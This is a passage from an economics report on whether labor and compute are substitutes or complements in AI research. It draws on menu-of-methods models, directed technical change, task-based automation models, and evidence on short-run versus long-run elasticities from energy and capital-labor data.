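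León-Ledesma and Satchi started from data on income shares instead. They took the idea of a smooth menu from Caselli and Coleman, who had used one in 2006 to explain differences between countries. Rich countries have many skilled workers and use them more efficiently than poor countries do, while poor countries are relatively better at using unskilled workers. Caselli and Coleman argued that each group of countries picks the methods that suit the workers it has. We would expect this pattern if producers move along a menu. However, skilled and unskilled workers are usually gross substitutes, unlike the inputs of a lab facing a compute ceiling.

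For capital and labor, León-Ledesma and Satchi favor the case where ω is zero. That menu is then a straight line on logarithmic scales. Its slope, which determines how income divides between the two inputs, is the same everywhere, so the shares stay constant in the long run whatever the ratio of capital to labor. In American data from 1929 to 2011 and British data from 1921 to 2012, the shares are roughly constant over the whole period, with sizeable fluctuations within it. León-Ledesma and Satchi treat switching methods as costly, as they did in their 2015 paper. One of their examples is a customer service firm that moves from telephone support to the web, which changes how much its equipment and its staff each contribute but requires a new way of organizing the work.

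An earlier paper, *A Note on Balanced Growth with a Less Than Unitary Elasticity of Substitution* (León-Ledesma and Satchi, 2010), argued more formally for a long-run elasticity of one. Firms there choose the weight α in the CES function. Without a penalty for extreme weights, some firms would use only capital and the others only labor, so the model includes one. León-Ledesma and Satchi wanted a penalty that keeps the same form when the units of measurement change, for example from hours of labor to days, and the simple one they found makes the long-run elasticity exactly one. But a requirement about units doesn't determine which methods exist. The menus in their 2019 article can have any exponent below the limit set by the firm's problem, in their measure of curvature, and a change of units only alters the weights on the two terms.

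This makes an ω of zero a reasonable benchmark for capital and labor in a whole economy, but none of it comes from data on compute and research.

### Taking complements past one

With any positive ω, gross complements remain gross complements in the long run, and at zero the elasticity is exactly one. To get past one, ω must be negative. Take ω = −0.2, so that the menu is

A_K^(−0.2) + A_L^(−0.2) = 2

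As A_K increases, the first term shrinks toward zero and A_L approaches 2^(−5), or 1/32. The lab can therefore make compute as productive as it likes without labor productivity falling below 1/32 of today's level. At ω = 0 the lab can also raise A_K without limit, but every doubling halves A_L, so A_L falls toward zero. Unlimited gains in compute productivity are enough to remove the ceiling, but the long-run σ exceeds one on this kind of menu only if the loss of labor productivity is also bounded.

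With a short-run ρ of −0.4,

1/ρ_LR = −2.5 + 5 = 2.5

so ρ_LR is 0.4 and σ rises from 0.71 to 1.67. Inputs that were gross complements have become gross substitutes through nothing more than augmentation. Ten times the labor makes research 4.1 times as fast, and a thousand times the labor makes it 206 times as fast, compared with 4.9 times if methods stay fixed.

This is consistent with the earlier proof that complements remain complements, because that proof assumed δ > −1 and here δ = −1.2 (equivalently, s = 1.2). In Acemoglu's model of scientists, s = 1.2 would make the exponent (1 − s)/2 negative, so better compute technology would make labor technology harder to improve. Acemoglu excludes this by limiting s to at most one. A fixed menu only describes which methods are available, so it can have ω = −0.2 without one line of research interfering with another.

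The formula for ρ_LR comes from setting the slope of output along the menu to zero, which could give a minimum instead of a maximum. The point is a maximum when ω is greater than ρ, so if both are negative, |ω| must be less than |ρ|. At ω = −0.6 and ρ = −0.4, the balanced method would be the worst on the menu. A lab with today's inputs could work almost 1.8 times as fast by making its compute enormously productive and accepting the fall in A_L. The lab would already have done this, so compute wouldn't be scarce today.

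León-Ledesma and Satchi give the same condition for a firm whose inputs are fixed, and a stricter one for a firm that also chooses how much of each input to hire at market prices. In this report's notation, the stricter condition is that ω exceeds σ − 1. For ρ = −0.4, σ − 1 is about −0.29, so ω = −0.2 satisfies both conditions. If ω lies between −0.4 and −0.29, the long-run isoquants bow outward, so there is strong relative bias between inputs that are gross complements in the short run.

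The example with ω = −0.2 requires very large changes in methods. With ten times the labor, the lab's best method makes compute 17 times as productive and labor one sixth as productive. With a thousand times the labor, the best method makes compute about 42,000 times as productive and labor about 1/24 as productive. The long-run function also implies that a lab with today's labor and almost no compute could still do research at 18% of its present speed. If the long-run σ is 1.67 at every mix of inputs, compute is not essential to AI research.

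A lab could have a menu like this over a limited range, and its long-run σ would then exceed one within that range. Whether the ceiling disappears depends on what methods are available after the lab has used up all those it knows today. If no method could ever make compute more than 50 times as productive, research at ρ = −0.4 could never exceed 283 times its present speed, whatever ω was up to that point.

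## Technologies that do more than multiply an input

The formulas so far for the long-run elasticity assume that technology multiplies one input or the other, but many innovations don't work this way. When American factories in the nineteenth century began to assemble goods from interchangeable parts, they changed the order of the work, the skills it needed and what the machines were for. According to Acemoglu, this change and the Industrial Revolution both reorganized production in ways that altered the elasticity of substitution as well as the productivity of each input.

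Technologies like these can favor the scarce input over the abundant one, which multipliers cannot do under Acemoglu's assumptions. They can also turn gross complements into gross substitutes without the unusual menus of technologies that multipliers require.

### Technology that favors the scarce input

In the simpler of Acemoglu's two counterexamples to weak relative bias, a lab's output is

Lθ + Kθ²

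and technology costs C₀θ²/2, where C₀ is a constant. (Acemoglu calls the inputs Z and L, so his version reads Zθ + Lθ².) The developer raises θ until the gain from a little more of it, L + 2Kθ, equals the extra cost, C₀θ. The best choice is therefore

θ = L/(C₀ − 2K)

as long as K is less than half of C₀. More labor leads to a higher θ. But labor's marginal product is θ and compute's is θ², so labor's relative marginal product is 1/θ, and a higher θ lowers it. The table shows what happens when labor doubles, with C₀ = 10 and K = 1.

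| | θ | Labor's marginal product | Compute's marginal product | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| L = 16, technology fixed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| L = 16, technology adjusted | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |

At any given θ, labor and compute are perfect substitutes, so the short-run elasticity is infinite and doubling labor leaves the ratio of labor's marginal product to compute's at 1. Once θ has adjusted, this ratio falls to 1/2, so the long-run elasticity is one. The elasticity is therefore lower in the long run than in the short run, the reverse of the usual pattern.

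The theorem on weak absolute bias still holds in this example. The new technology doubles labor's marginal product, and labor becomes less productive relative to compute at the margin only because compute's marginal product quadruples.

In Acemoglu's other counterexample, the developer chooses the elasticity itself by choosing the technology ρ in the production function (K^ρ + L^ρ)^(1/ρ). Labor's relative marginal product is (L/K)^(ρ−1), so a lower ρ reduces it when labor is the more plentiful input. Acemoglu starts with 2 units of labor, 1 unit of compute, and a cost function that makes ρ = 0.1 the best choice. He shows that extra labor then leads the developer to lower ρ.

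If ρ falls to 0.09 and both inputs stay at their original amounts, labor's marginal product rises from 377 to 811, so absolute bias holds here too. Compute's marginal product rises by a slightly larger proportion, from 703 to 1,524, so the ratio of labor's marginal product to compute's falls from 0.536 to 0.532.

The marginal products are so large because the weights on the two inputs do not add up to one. With one unit of each input, output is 2^(1/ρ), which is 4 at ρ = 0.5 and 1,024 at ρ = 0.1. So a developer who lowers ρ mostly gets a huge general gain in productivity, along with poorer substitution between the inputs.

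### The condition on scale

In both counterexamples, more labor makes the lab bigger, and a bigger lab buys more of an expensive technology that favors compute. For small changes, only this scale effect can break weak relative bias. *An Elementary Theory of Directed Technical Change and Wage Inequality* (Loebbing, 2022) proved that the bias holds for any kind of technology, provided that raising all inputs in the same proportion doesn't change which input the technology favors.

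The proof, which Löbbing's thesis sets out in full, uses isoquants. Suppose that with a lab's old methods, 13 units of labor and 8 of compute yield as much as 10 units of each. The old methods are the best ones for the balanced mix and the new methods are the best ones for the labor-heavy mix, so the new methods yield no more than the old ones at the balanced mix and no less at the labor-heavy one. With the new methods, moving from the balanced mix to the labor-heavy one therefore raises output or leaves it unchanged. If it raises output, a unit of labor must make up for more lost compute than it did with the old methods, so labor's relative marginal product is higher.

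This argument covers only moves along an isoquant. Any other increase in L/K combines such a move with a proportional change in both inputs, which by assumption doesn't affect the bias. If the change in L/K is large, the proof also requires any technology that favors labor at one mix of inputs to favor it at every mix.

The example with θ² violates the condition on scale. If labor and compute both double from L = 8 and K = 1, the best θ rises from 1 to 16/(10 − 4), or about 2.7, and labor's relative marginal product falls from 1 to 0.375, although the ratio of labor to compute hasn't changed.

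We can also split the original change, from 8 units of labor to 16, into two parts. Moving along the old isoquant to the new ratio takes the lab to about 8.5 units of labor and 0.53 of compute. The best θ there is 0.95, so technology shifts toward labor, as the theorem predicts. Scaling both inputs by a factor of 1.9 then takes the lab to 16 units of labor and 1 of compute and raises θ to 2, so all of the bias against labor comes from the increase in scale.

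A lab with constant returns that picks from a fixed set of methods meets the condition, because doubling both inputs doubles the output of every method and leaves their ranking unchanged. The setting of Acemoglu's theorem about multipliers also meets it. There, the cost of technology doesn't grow with the lab, but the functions are homothetic, so a larger lab improves A_L and A_K in the same proportion.

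Loebbing's result implies a LeChatelier principle for relative demand. When labor becomes more abundant relative to compute, labor's relative marginal product falls by no more in the long run than in the short run. The long-run σ is therefore at least as high as the short-run σ, unless the bias is so strong that labor's relative price rises. For any technology that meets the condition, this rules out the fall in σ from 0.5 to 0.4 that the ordinary principle allows.

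The condition is restrictive for an AI lab with fixed compute, because adding labor raises both the lab's scale and its ratio of labor to compute. Suppose that only a very large lab would pay for a system that launches and tracks thousands of experiments at once, and that this system makes compute more valuable relative to labor. Growth could then lead the lab to adopt technology that favors compute, the scarce input.

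### Choosing how well the inputs substitute

Choosing an elasticity is a different problem when the available methods are equally well suited to today's inputs. For example, two methods might put equal weights on labor and compute. One is rigid, with σ = 0.5, and gives today's speed at today's inputs (L = K = 1). The other is flexible, with σ = 2, but wastes 20% of its output. Because the waste is a fixed share of output, the choice between them depends only on the ratio of the inputs, so Loebbing's condition holds.

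| Labor | Speed, rigid method | Speed, flexible method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 213 |
| Unlimited | 2 | no limit |

The lab uses the rigid method today and switches when it has about three times as much labor. At the switch, labor's relative marginal product jumps from 0.11 to 0.57, and the compute ceiling disappears. (If the lab can run both methods side by side, the jump becomes a range of input ratios over which the relative price stays constant.)

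The size of the waste affects when the lab switches but not whether it does, because the rigid method can never go faster than twice today's speed, while the flexible one has no speed limit. Even if the flexible method wasted 99% of its output, the lab would switch at about 740 times today's labor.

An observer of this lab today would see a σ of 0.5 and no use of the flexible method, because that method isn't worth using yet. The theory doesn't determine whether such a method exists for a given activity. But it does show that the earlier result that complements remain complements depends on restricting technology to multipliers with rising relative costs.

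### Dividing tasks between inputs

Other innovations change which input does which task. In *Modeling Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) argue that economists should think of automation as machines taking over tasks from workers, instead of as something that multiplies capital or labor.

Acemoglu and Restrepo argue against modeling automation as a multiplier mainly because doing so gives the wrong predictions. With constant returns to scale, a technology that multiplies capital can never lower wages, and it raises labor's share of income when σ is below one. Automation lowers labor's share whatever the elasticity, and it can also lower wages if the machines are only slightly cheaper than the workers they replace. In an example Acemoglu and Restrepo construct with an elasticity of 0.7, automation lowers wages whenever the capital stock is worth between 2 and 6.5 years of output, a range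 that includes the American figure of about 3.

In their model, output combines a range of tasks, which we can number from 0 to 1. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is σ̂. Capital does the tasks below a threshold I, and labor does the rest. Capital's productivity in task i is η(i) and labor's is γ(i), and γ(i)/η(i) rises with i, so labor has its greatest advantage in the tasks with high numbers. Let a be the sum (strictly, the integral) of η(i)^(σ̂−1) over capital's tasks, and b the sum of γ(i)^(σ̂−1) over labor's tasks. If the threshold stays where it is, output is

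Y = [a^(1/σ̂) K^((σ̂−1)/σ̂) + b^(1/σ̂) L^((σ̂−1)/σ̂)]^(σ̂/(σ̂−1))

This is a CES function, so when the division of tasks is fixed, the elasticity between the two inputs is simply the elasticity between tasks:

σ_fixed = σ̂

Extra labor can then only do more of the tasks that labor already does. *The Race Between Machine and Man* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2016) includes a fuller version of the model in which tasks also use intermediate goods and σ̂ becomes a weighted average of two elasticities. Acemoglu and Restrepo also work out what happens when firms can move tasks from one input to the other.

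A firm that is free to do so gives each task to whichever input does it more cheaply. The threshold then lies at the task where labor's advantage exactly offsets its price:

MP_L/MP_K = γ(I)/η(I)

When labor becomes abundant and its relative price falls, labor becomes the cheaper input for some tasks just below the threshold. Let ε be the percentage by which γ/η changes when the threshold moves by one percentage point of all tasks. A 1% fall in labor's relative price then moves 1/ε points of tasks to labor. Let Λ be the percentage by which each point raises the demand for labor relative to capital, at given prices. Adding this to the response with a fixed division gives

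σ_free = σ̂ + Λ/ε, where Λ = η(I)^(σ̂−1)/a + γ(I)^(σ̂−1)/b

Acemoglu and Restrepo derive the formula for capital that is equally productive in every task, but the same steps work when its productivity varies. Both Λ and ε are positive, so σ_free is always higher than σ̂. The difference is large when ε is small, that is, when labor's productivity relative to capital's is about the same in all the tasks near the threshold. In *Tasks At Work*, a review of these models, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) accordingly describe comparative advantage across tasks as governing substitution between inputs.

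Free reassignment can belong to the short run or the long run, depending on the activity. If people already know how to do a task with either input, moving it from one to the other may take only a change of instructions. If no one has yet invented a way to do the task with labor, moving it to labor is a change in technology.

### When reassignment carries the elasticity past one

If σ̂ is below one, free reassignment makes the inputs gross substitutes when

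Λ/ε > 1 − σ̂

With σ̂ = 0.5, for example, a 1% fall in labor's relative price must move enough tasks to raise the use of labor relative to capital by more than half a percent.

For a numerical case, let compute take the place of capital and set σ̂ = 0.5. Suppose that compute's productivity in task i is 1/i² and labor's is 1/(1 − i)². The two are equally good at the middle task. At i = 0.1 compute is 81 times as productive as labor, and at i = 0.9 labor is 81 times as productive as compute. With the threshold at I, the production function becomes

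1/Y = ¼ × [I⁴/K + (1 − I)⁴/L]

With one unit of each input, the best threshold is ½. If labor increases and the threshold stays there, the lab can never more than double its speed. If the threshold is free, the best choice satisfies I/(1 − I) = (K/L)^(1/3). Putting this back into the production function, and measuring speed as a multiple of today's, gives

Y = [½K^(1/3) + ½L^(1/3)]³

This is another CES function, with ρ = 1/3 and therefore σ = 1.5. The general formula gives the same value, because Λ and ε are equal at every threshold in this example, so σ_free = 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.

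| Labor | Labor's share of tasks when free | Speed, division fixed | Speed, division free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 68% | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 91% | 2.0 | 166 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 2 | no limit |

With a thousand times the labor, compute does only the 9% of tasks where it has the greatest advantage. The same chips are then spread over far fewer tasks, so each gets much more computing power.

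Dividing tasks between labor and compute has the same mathematics as choosing from a menu of methods. In the CES formula with multipliers, this division of tasks corresponds to the menu with exponent ω = −0.25. The exponent can be negative here because the lab can concentrate its compute on an ever smaller set of tasks, while labor, which starts on half the tasks, can spread to all of them at most.

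The result also holds in Acemoglu and Restrepo's own model of balanced growth, where capital is equally productive in every task and labor's productivity rises exponentially across tasks, as e^(Ai). Then ε equals A, and the second term of Λ alone is larger than (1 − σ̂)A, so σ_free exceeds one however low σ̂ is.

That is hard to reconcile with *Modeling Automation*, which reports that most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor lie between 0.5 and 1. Perhaps firms in the data could not reassign tasks freely, or labor's advantage changes so abruptly around the threshold that few tasks are worth moving.

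Their model gives a reason for the first explanation. Labor can do every task, but machines can do only those that someone has already automated. If machines are much cheaper than workers in the last automated task, a modest fall in wages doesn't make firms give any tasks back to labor, and σ̂ applies. σ_free applies only after wages have fallen far enough to close that gap, so an estimate based on small changes in wages would miss it.

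In the full model of *The Race Between Machine and Man*, inventors choose between automating existing tasks and creating new ones in which labor has the advantage. In 2000, for example, about 70% of American software developers had new job titles. A wave of automation makes production with labor cheaper, which discourages further automation and encourages new tasks. Labor's share of income then tends to recover, unless capital is so cheap in the long run that firms automate everything. Unlike in Acemoglu's earlier model with multipliers, this recovery doesn't require a short-run σ below one.

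In two other task models, technology also shifts toward the growing input. *Endogenous task-based technical change* (2020) finds weak absolute and weak relative bias, but not strong bias, so an input's price still falls as it becomes more abundant. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines improve as data accumulate. If tasks are gross complements, better machines in tasks already automated tend to reduce capital's share of income, because spending shifts to the tasks that lag behind (the Baumol effect). But machines also take over new tasks, and this effect is larger, so capital's share grows.

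Reorganization doesn't always take the elasticity past one. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), each firm uses its inputs in fixed proportions, and the economy substitutes between inputs only through changes in the mix of firms. Under additional assumptions, the whole economy follows a CES function, with an elasticity that the model assumes is below one. How firms organize work affects the function's parameters, so an elasticity estimated from aggregate data may partly reflect how firms organized work at the time.

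### Tasks that only one input can do

In the numerical case, labor could do any task, even if it did some of them very badly. Now suppose that a fifth of the tasks, those numbered below 0.2, need compute. In AI research, these might be measurements that nobody can replace by thinking. With unlimited labor, the lab gives every other task to labor and all of its compute to this fifth. Since tasks are gross complements, the limited output of the compute-only tasks then caps the whole. In the general model, this ceiling is

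a_c^(1/(σ̂−1)) × K

where a_c is the sum of η(i)^(σ̂−1) over the compute-only tasks alone. When σ̂ is below one, the exponent is negative, so a smaller set of compute-only tasks means a higher ceiling. The ceiling disappears if σ̂ is one or more, because the lab can then make up for a shortage in one task with plenty in the others.

| Labor | Speed, no compute-only tasks | Speed, 10% compute-only | Speed, 20% compute-only |
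|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 166 | 165 | 62 |
| 1,000,000 | 129,000 | 1,242 | 78 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 1,250 | 78 |

The compute-only tasks make no difference at first, because compute would be doing them anyway. If a fifth of the tasks are compute-only, labor has taken over all the others once it reaches 64 times today's level, and the elasticity then drops from 1.5 to 0.5. Before then, the lab's inputs and output would look the same as those of a lab without a ceiling. Someone who estimated σ from them would get the correct value, 1.5, but wrongly infer that no ceiling exists.

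The term "bottleneck" can be misleading here, because a bottleneck doesn't always put a ceiling on output. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) uses Restrepo's definition, by which a task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that task or its marginal product does too. The task imposes a ceiling only if its amount has to grow without limit. Suppose two tasks have an elasticity of substitution of 2, and the amount of one is fixed while the other grows. Output then grows without limit, and so does the marginal product of the fixed task. More of the fixed task would be extremely valuable, but output can keep growing without it.

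The same reasoning applies to tasks that only people can do. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews several growth models in which research steps that are hard to automate or improve limit how much AI can speed up the discovery of ideas. These limits can change. In the example, halving the compute-only share from 20% to 10% raises the ceiling sixteenfold, so a lab that kept finding ways to do more tasks without compute could keep raising its ceiling.

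How quickly the share shrinks then matters. Tadepalli studies a model of AI research in which AI gradually takes over tasks from people. If the share of human-only tasks falls too slowly, those tasks account for a growing part of the effective cost of research and eventually limit how fast research can go, however productive AI becomes at everything else.

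## Measured short-run and long-run elasticities in other industries

Fossil fuel provides an unusually clear test of how far production can adapt to a scarce input. Its price jumped in 1973, stayed high until the early 1980s, fell until the late 1990s, and then rose again. If the theory is right, American businesses should have found fuel hard to replace at first and easier to replace once they had developed ways to save it.

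Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2012), in *Energy-Saving Technical Change*, looked for this pattern in American data from 1949 to 2009. They treated output as a CES function of fossil energy E and a combined input of capital and labor, with a multiplier A_E on energy and another on the combined input. In competitive markets an input's price equals its marginal product, so for any assumed σ the data determine what A_E must have been:

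A_E = constant × (Y/E) × (energy's share of income)^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 0.8 the exponent is −4, so a doubling of energy's share implies that energy technology (A_E) fell to a sixteenth of its previous level. At σ = 0.02 the exponent is about −0.02, and the same doubling implies a fall of only 1.4%. In the data, energy's share followed its price closely, because businesses used almost as much fuel when it was expensive as when it was cheap. With σ = 0.8, A_E would have had to rise by more than 50,000% between 1980 and 1998. Technology does not improve that fast, so Hassler and his coauthors concluded that 0.8 is far too high.

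They estimated σ by assuming that both technologies grow at steady average rates with random shocks, then finding the value that best fits the data with small shocks. Their estimate was 0.0044, with a standard error of 0.0127, so the annual data are consistent with no substitution. The estimate excludes fuel for private cars, for which demand responds more quickly.

### Energy saving after 1973

With σ close to zero, the implied energy technology is smooth, and its growth rate changes with the price of fuel.

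| Period | Price of fossil fuel | Growth of A_E per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1949–1973 | falling | 0.15% |
| 1973–1981 | rising steeply | 3.69% |
| 1982–1998 | falling | 1.80% |
| Late 1990s–2009 | rising | 2.35% |

After fuel became scarce, technology became more fuel-efficient, as the theory predicts for gross complements. The published version, *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2021), also combines a very low short-run elasticity with significant substitution in the long run.

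But A_E measures more than technology. When σ is near zero, A_E is almost the same as output per unit of fossil fuel, so it rises when engineers invent a better furnace, but also when a factory buys a better furnace that was already on sale, a utility switches from coal to nuclear power, or the economy shifts from steel toward services. A_E's continued growth of 1.8% a year while fuel was getting cheaper might partly reflect the gradual replacement of pre-1973 machines.

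The long-run elasticity in the 2012 paper comes from a model in which a fixed amount of research effort is divided between saving energy and saving capital and labor. Each technology's growth rate depends only on the effort devoted to it. This is full state dependence, so the long-run σ is one. With no state dependence, the earlier formula would give a long-run σ of only 0.51 for a short-run σ of 0.02.

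An elasticity of one implies that energy's share of income has no lasting trend. *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2021) notes that the share looks fairly stable once short-run swings are removed. But sixty years of data with one big rise and fall in the price probably aren't enough to distinguish a long-run σ of one from, say, 0.7.

The two papers' estimates of the long-run energy share differ widely, because the data constrain it only loosely. In the model, the share depends on how much energy-saving technology, A_E, improves when the economy gives up other progress. The 2012 paper found that one percentage point less growth in the technology for capital and labor went with 1.23 points more growth in A_E. That implies a long-run energy share of 1/(1 + 1.23), or 45%, if oil is the only source of energy. A 2019 version of the later paper puts the share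 a little below 10%. By the same formula, one point less growth in the technology for capital and labor would then have to go with more than nine points more growth in A_E. Without directed technical change, the share would go to 100%.

### Why one record fits many elasticities

Hassler and his coauthors had to assume that technology grows smoothly because prices and quantities alone are not enough to estimate σ. In 1978 Peter Diamond, Daniel McFadden and Miguel Rodriguez proved that, without further assumptions, a single time series of output, inputs and prices does not determine both the elasticity of substitution and the bias of technical change.

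Suppose that capital per worker rises by 10% and the return on capital falls by 10% relative to the wage. Two explanations fit equally well:

σ = 1: abundance lowers capital's relative return by 10%, and technology has no bias.

σ = 0.5: abundance lowers it by 20%, and technology biased toward capital raises it by 10%.

A σ of 2 with a 5% bias against capital would fit too. More years of data do not help if technology can change in any way from year to year, because each year adds one new movement in relative prices and one new unknown bias.

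The log-linear menu that León-Ledesma and Satchi favor would explain why the income shares of capital and labor in whole economies are stable over decades, even though most short-run estimates of σ are well below one. But shares could also be stable with σ below one on every horizon, if all lasting technical progress augmented labor and kept effective labor growing as fast as capital. León-Ledesma and Satchi answer that it is hard to explain why progress would take only this form, and that the steady fall in the relative price of investment goods suggests that some of it augments capital.

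Other economists, including Thomas Piketty, have argued that capital's share is rising and that the long-run σ is above one. Critics dispute the measurements. As León-Ledesma and Satchi note, either view implies a gap between the short-run and long-run σ if the short-run σ is below one, though the credibility of that gap depends on the underlying assumptions about technology.

Measuring the bias would not show what caused it. In the example with σ = 0.5, suppose we knew that technology had raised capital's relative return by 10%. If the abundance of capital induced that change, the long-run σ is one. If inventors would have made the same discoveries anyway, the long-run σ is still 0.5. Someone who compares prices and quantities decades apart, and attributes the whole change to substitution, will estimate a σ of one in both cases.

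### Old equipment

New technology is only one reason a long-run estimate might be higher than a short-run one. Firms may also replace old equipment, customers may switch firms, and errors in the data may make the short-run estimate too low. Only the development of new technology is equilibrium bias in the sense of Acemoglu's models of directed research.

Old equipment slows the response of energy use to prices. A company planning a power station can choose how much fuel it will burn per unit of electricity, but that number is hard to change once the station is built. Economists call this kind of capital putty-clay. Even without new inventions, fuel use per unit of output therefore responds little to price in the first year and much more over the life of the equipment.

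Within a country, energy use responds little to price changes over time, but it differs a lot between countries with different prices. Atkeson and Kehoe (1997), in *Models of energy use*, showed that two models reproduce this pattern. One is a putty-clay model, in which capital and energy are complements in the short run and substitutes in the long run. In the other, which Robert Pindyck and Julio Rotemberg proposed in 1983, capital is costly to adjust, and capital and energy are strong complements in both the short and the long run.

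When a tax doubles the price of energy, long-run output falls by 5.3% in the putty-clay model and by 33% in the other model. In the other model, capital and energy are strong complements even in the long run, so a country can use much less energy only by having much less capital, and therefore less output. In the putty-clay model, the country can build machines that use less energy. A large long-run response of energy use to its price is therefore weak evidence of a high long-run σ, because the response can come from lower output rather than substitution. A firm's elasticity of demand for labor differs from σ for the same reason.

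Some evidence favors the putty-clay account. Struckmeyer (1987), in *The Putty-Clay Perspective on the Capital-Energy Complementarity Debate*, found that capital and energy are long-run substitutes when one measures the technique firms choose for new equipment. But when he tested the putty-clay model against a standard model without its rigidity, neither described the data adequately.

Invention and replacement can be hard to tell apart by their timing, because new technology often arrives inside new machines. *Short- and Long-Run Dynamics of Energy Demand* (Antosiewicz and Witajewski-Baltvilks, 2019) combines putty-clay capital with induced technical change and shows that the elasticity of energy demand approaches its long-run level exponentially, at a rate that depends on how fast capital wears out. If firms replace 10% of their machines each year and change nothing else, about 65% of the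 gap between the short-run and long-run elasticities closes within ten years, whether the replacements are new inventions or old designs that used to be too expensive.

The menu models count a switch between known methods as a change in technology, so the boundary between the two is partly a matter of definition. The distinction still matters for forecasting, because a gap between short-run and long-run elasticities that comes from existing designs cannot keep growing after everyone has bought the best of them, whereas invention can add new designs.

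### Shifts between firms

Substitution can also happen without any firm changing its methods. When wages rise, a labor-intensive factory has to raise its prices more than a highly automated competitor does, and some of its customers switch. Production as a whole then uses more capital per worker, even if neither factory does.

Manufacturing is the best-studied case, and forecasters of AI research sometimes use its estimates. In *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, Oberfield and Raval (2021) used data on individual plants to estimate that the aggregate σ between capital and labor in American manufacturing is 0.5 to 0.7 and has declined slightly since the 1970s. In a 2014 version of the paper, they estimated that σ was stable at about 0.7, and considerably higher in less developed countries.

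A conference version of the paper shows that the aggregate elasticity is a weighted average of the elasticity within plants and the elasticity of demand for the plants' products. The weight on demand is larger when plants differ more in how much capital they use. For illustration, if the elasticity within plants were 0.5, the elasticity of demand 4, and the weight on demand 5%, the aggregate would be 0.68. An economist who compared a study of single plants over a few years with a study of the whole industry over decades would then find a gap of 0.18 that had nothing to do with invention.

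### Errors in the data

A gap can even appear when σ is the same on every horizon. Suppose the true σ is 0.8, and a researcher estimates it by regressing the ratio of inputs on their relative price, which the data measure with some error. The estimate then shrinks toward zero:

estimated σ = true σ × V/(V + N)

Here V is the variance of true changes in the relative price and N is the variance of the errors. From one year to the next, true changes may be no larger than the errors. If V equals N, the estimate is 0.4. Over a decade, true changes are much larger, and if V is ten times N, the estimate is 0.73. The estimate nearly doubles even though the true elasticity is the same, because the errors are smaller relative to the true changes.

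The error has the opposite effect when a researcher regresses relative prices on relative quantities, as is common in research on skilled and unskilled workers. The coefficient then measures −1/σ. Errors in the quantities shrink it toward zero, which makes σ look too high. Havranek, Irsova and colleagues, in *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable Than Commonly Thought*, collected 729 estimates of σ from 76 studies, which averaged 1.9. After they corrected for this error and for publication bias, the estimate for the United States was between 0.6 and 0.9.

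Strong bias in Acemoglu's model requires the factors to be gross substitutes, so that correction undermines his calculation for the skill premium, which assumed a σ between 1.4 and 2.

### What the averages for capital and labor show

Economists have estimated σ between capital and labor thousands of times without agreeing on its value. Knoblach and Stöckl (2019), in *What determines the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor?*, plotted 852 estimates for the American economy from 49 studies. Most lie between zero and a little above one, with a peak at 0.9 to 1, but more of them lie around 0.3 and 0.7.

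Part of the spread in estimates comes from the choice of equation. In theory, one can estimate σ equally well from how output per worker varies with the wage or from how output per unit of capital varies with the return on capital. But in several American studies, the wage equation gives consistently higher values. Some economists attribute this to putty-clay capital, so the two equations may partly be measuring elasticities over different horizons.

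Two groups of economists have tried to estimate a single elasticity by meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies. Michael Knoblach and his coauthors used 2,419 US estimates from 77 studies and put the long-run elasticity for the whole economy between 0.45 and 0.87, according to *Endogenous Sigma-Augmenting Technological Change* (Kemnitz and Knoblach 2020).

Gechert, Havranek and colleagues found a lower elasticity in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*. The 3,186 estimates they collected from 121 studies average 0.9. They attribute this high average to publication bias, comparisons between countries, and studies that leave out the equation for capital. Without these problems, the average would be 0.3.

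Publication bias can greatly inflate estimates of σ because a negative σ makes no economic sense, and researchers who get one are likely to try a different specification. Suppose the true σ is 0.3 and estimates of it have a standard error of 0.5. By chance, more than a quarter will be negative. If researchers discard those and publish the rest, the published estimates will average 0.53.

This kind of selection can also create a gap between short-run and long-run estimates. Long-run studies often have less independent information, since a fifty-year record contains only five separate decades. If short-run studies have a standard error of 0.2, few of their estimates will be negative, and the published average will be 0.33. If long-run studies have a standard error of 0.5, their published average will be 0.53, even though the true elasticity is the same.

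For capital and labor, the averages from the two meta-analyses give much weaker evidence of a gap between short-run and long-run elasticities than the energy data do. The meta-analyses differ in their samples and corrections as well as in horizon, so we can't treat the difference between their results as the effect of time. Gechert and his coauthors got 0.3 by correcting a mixture of estimates from many settings, and it is not a short-run figure. If it were, Acemoglu's formula would give a long-run σ of 0.48 with δ = 1 and 0.59 with δ = 0, both within the other meta-analysis's long-run range of 0.45 to 0.87.

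Kemnitz and Knoblach also found that estimates of σ are higher for more recent periods, by about 0.03 to 0.05 per decade. At that pace, σ would take 60 to 100 years to rise from 0.7 to 1. They explain the trend with a model in which firms invest in research that may discover methods with a higher σ, much like the lab that can switch from a rigid method to a flexible one. Oberfield and Raval, however, found a slight decline in manufacturing. Even if the upward trend is real, it would mean that substitution is easier now than it was in 1960, not that it becomes easier as firms adjust to a particular shortage.

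### Designs that separate substitution from bias

One way around the impossibility result is to restrict how technology can move. Hassler and his coauthors require it to grow smoothly. For energy, this narrows the plausible values of σ considerably, because prices swung so much that a high σ gives absurd results. It would narrow them much less for capital and labor, whose relative price moves more gently. The method also has a weakness as a test of induced bias, because they treat technology as independent of prices in the estimation and then conclude that it responds to them. Their conclusion about the short run probably still holds. If inventors had responded to prices within the year, the energy savings would have looked like substitution and raised the estimated σ, but the estimate was near zero.

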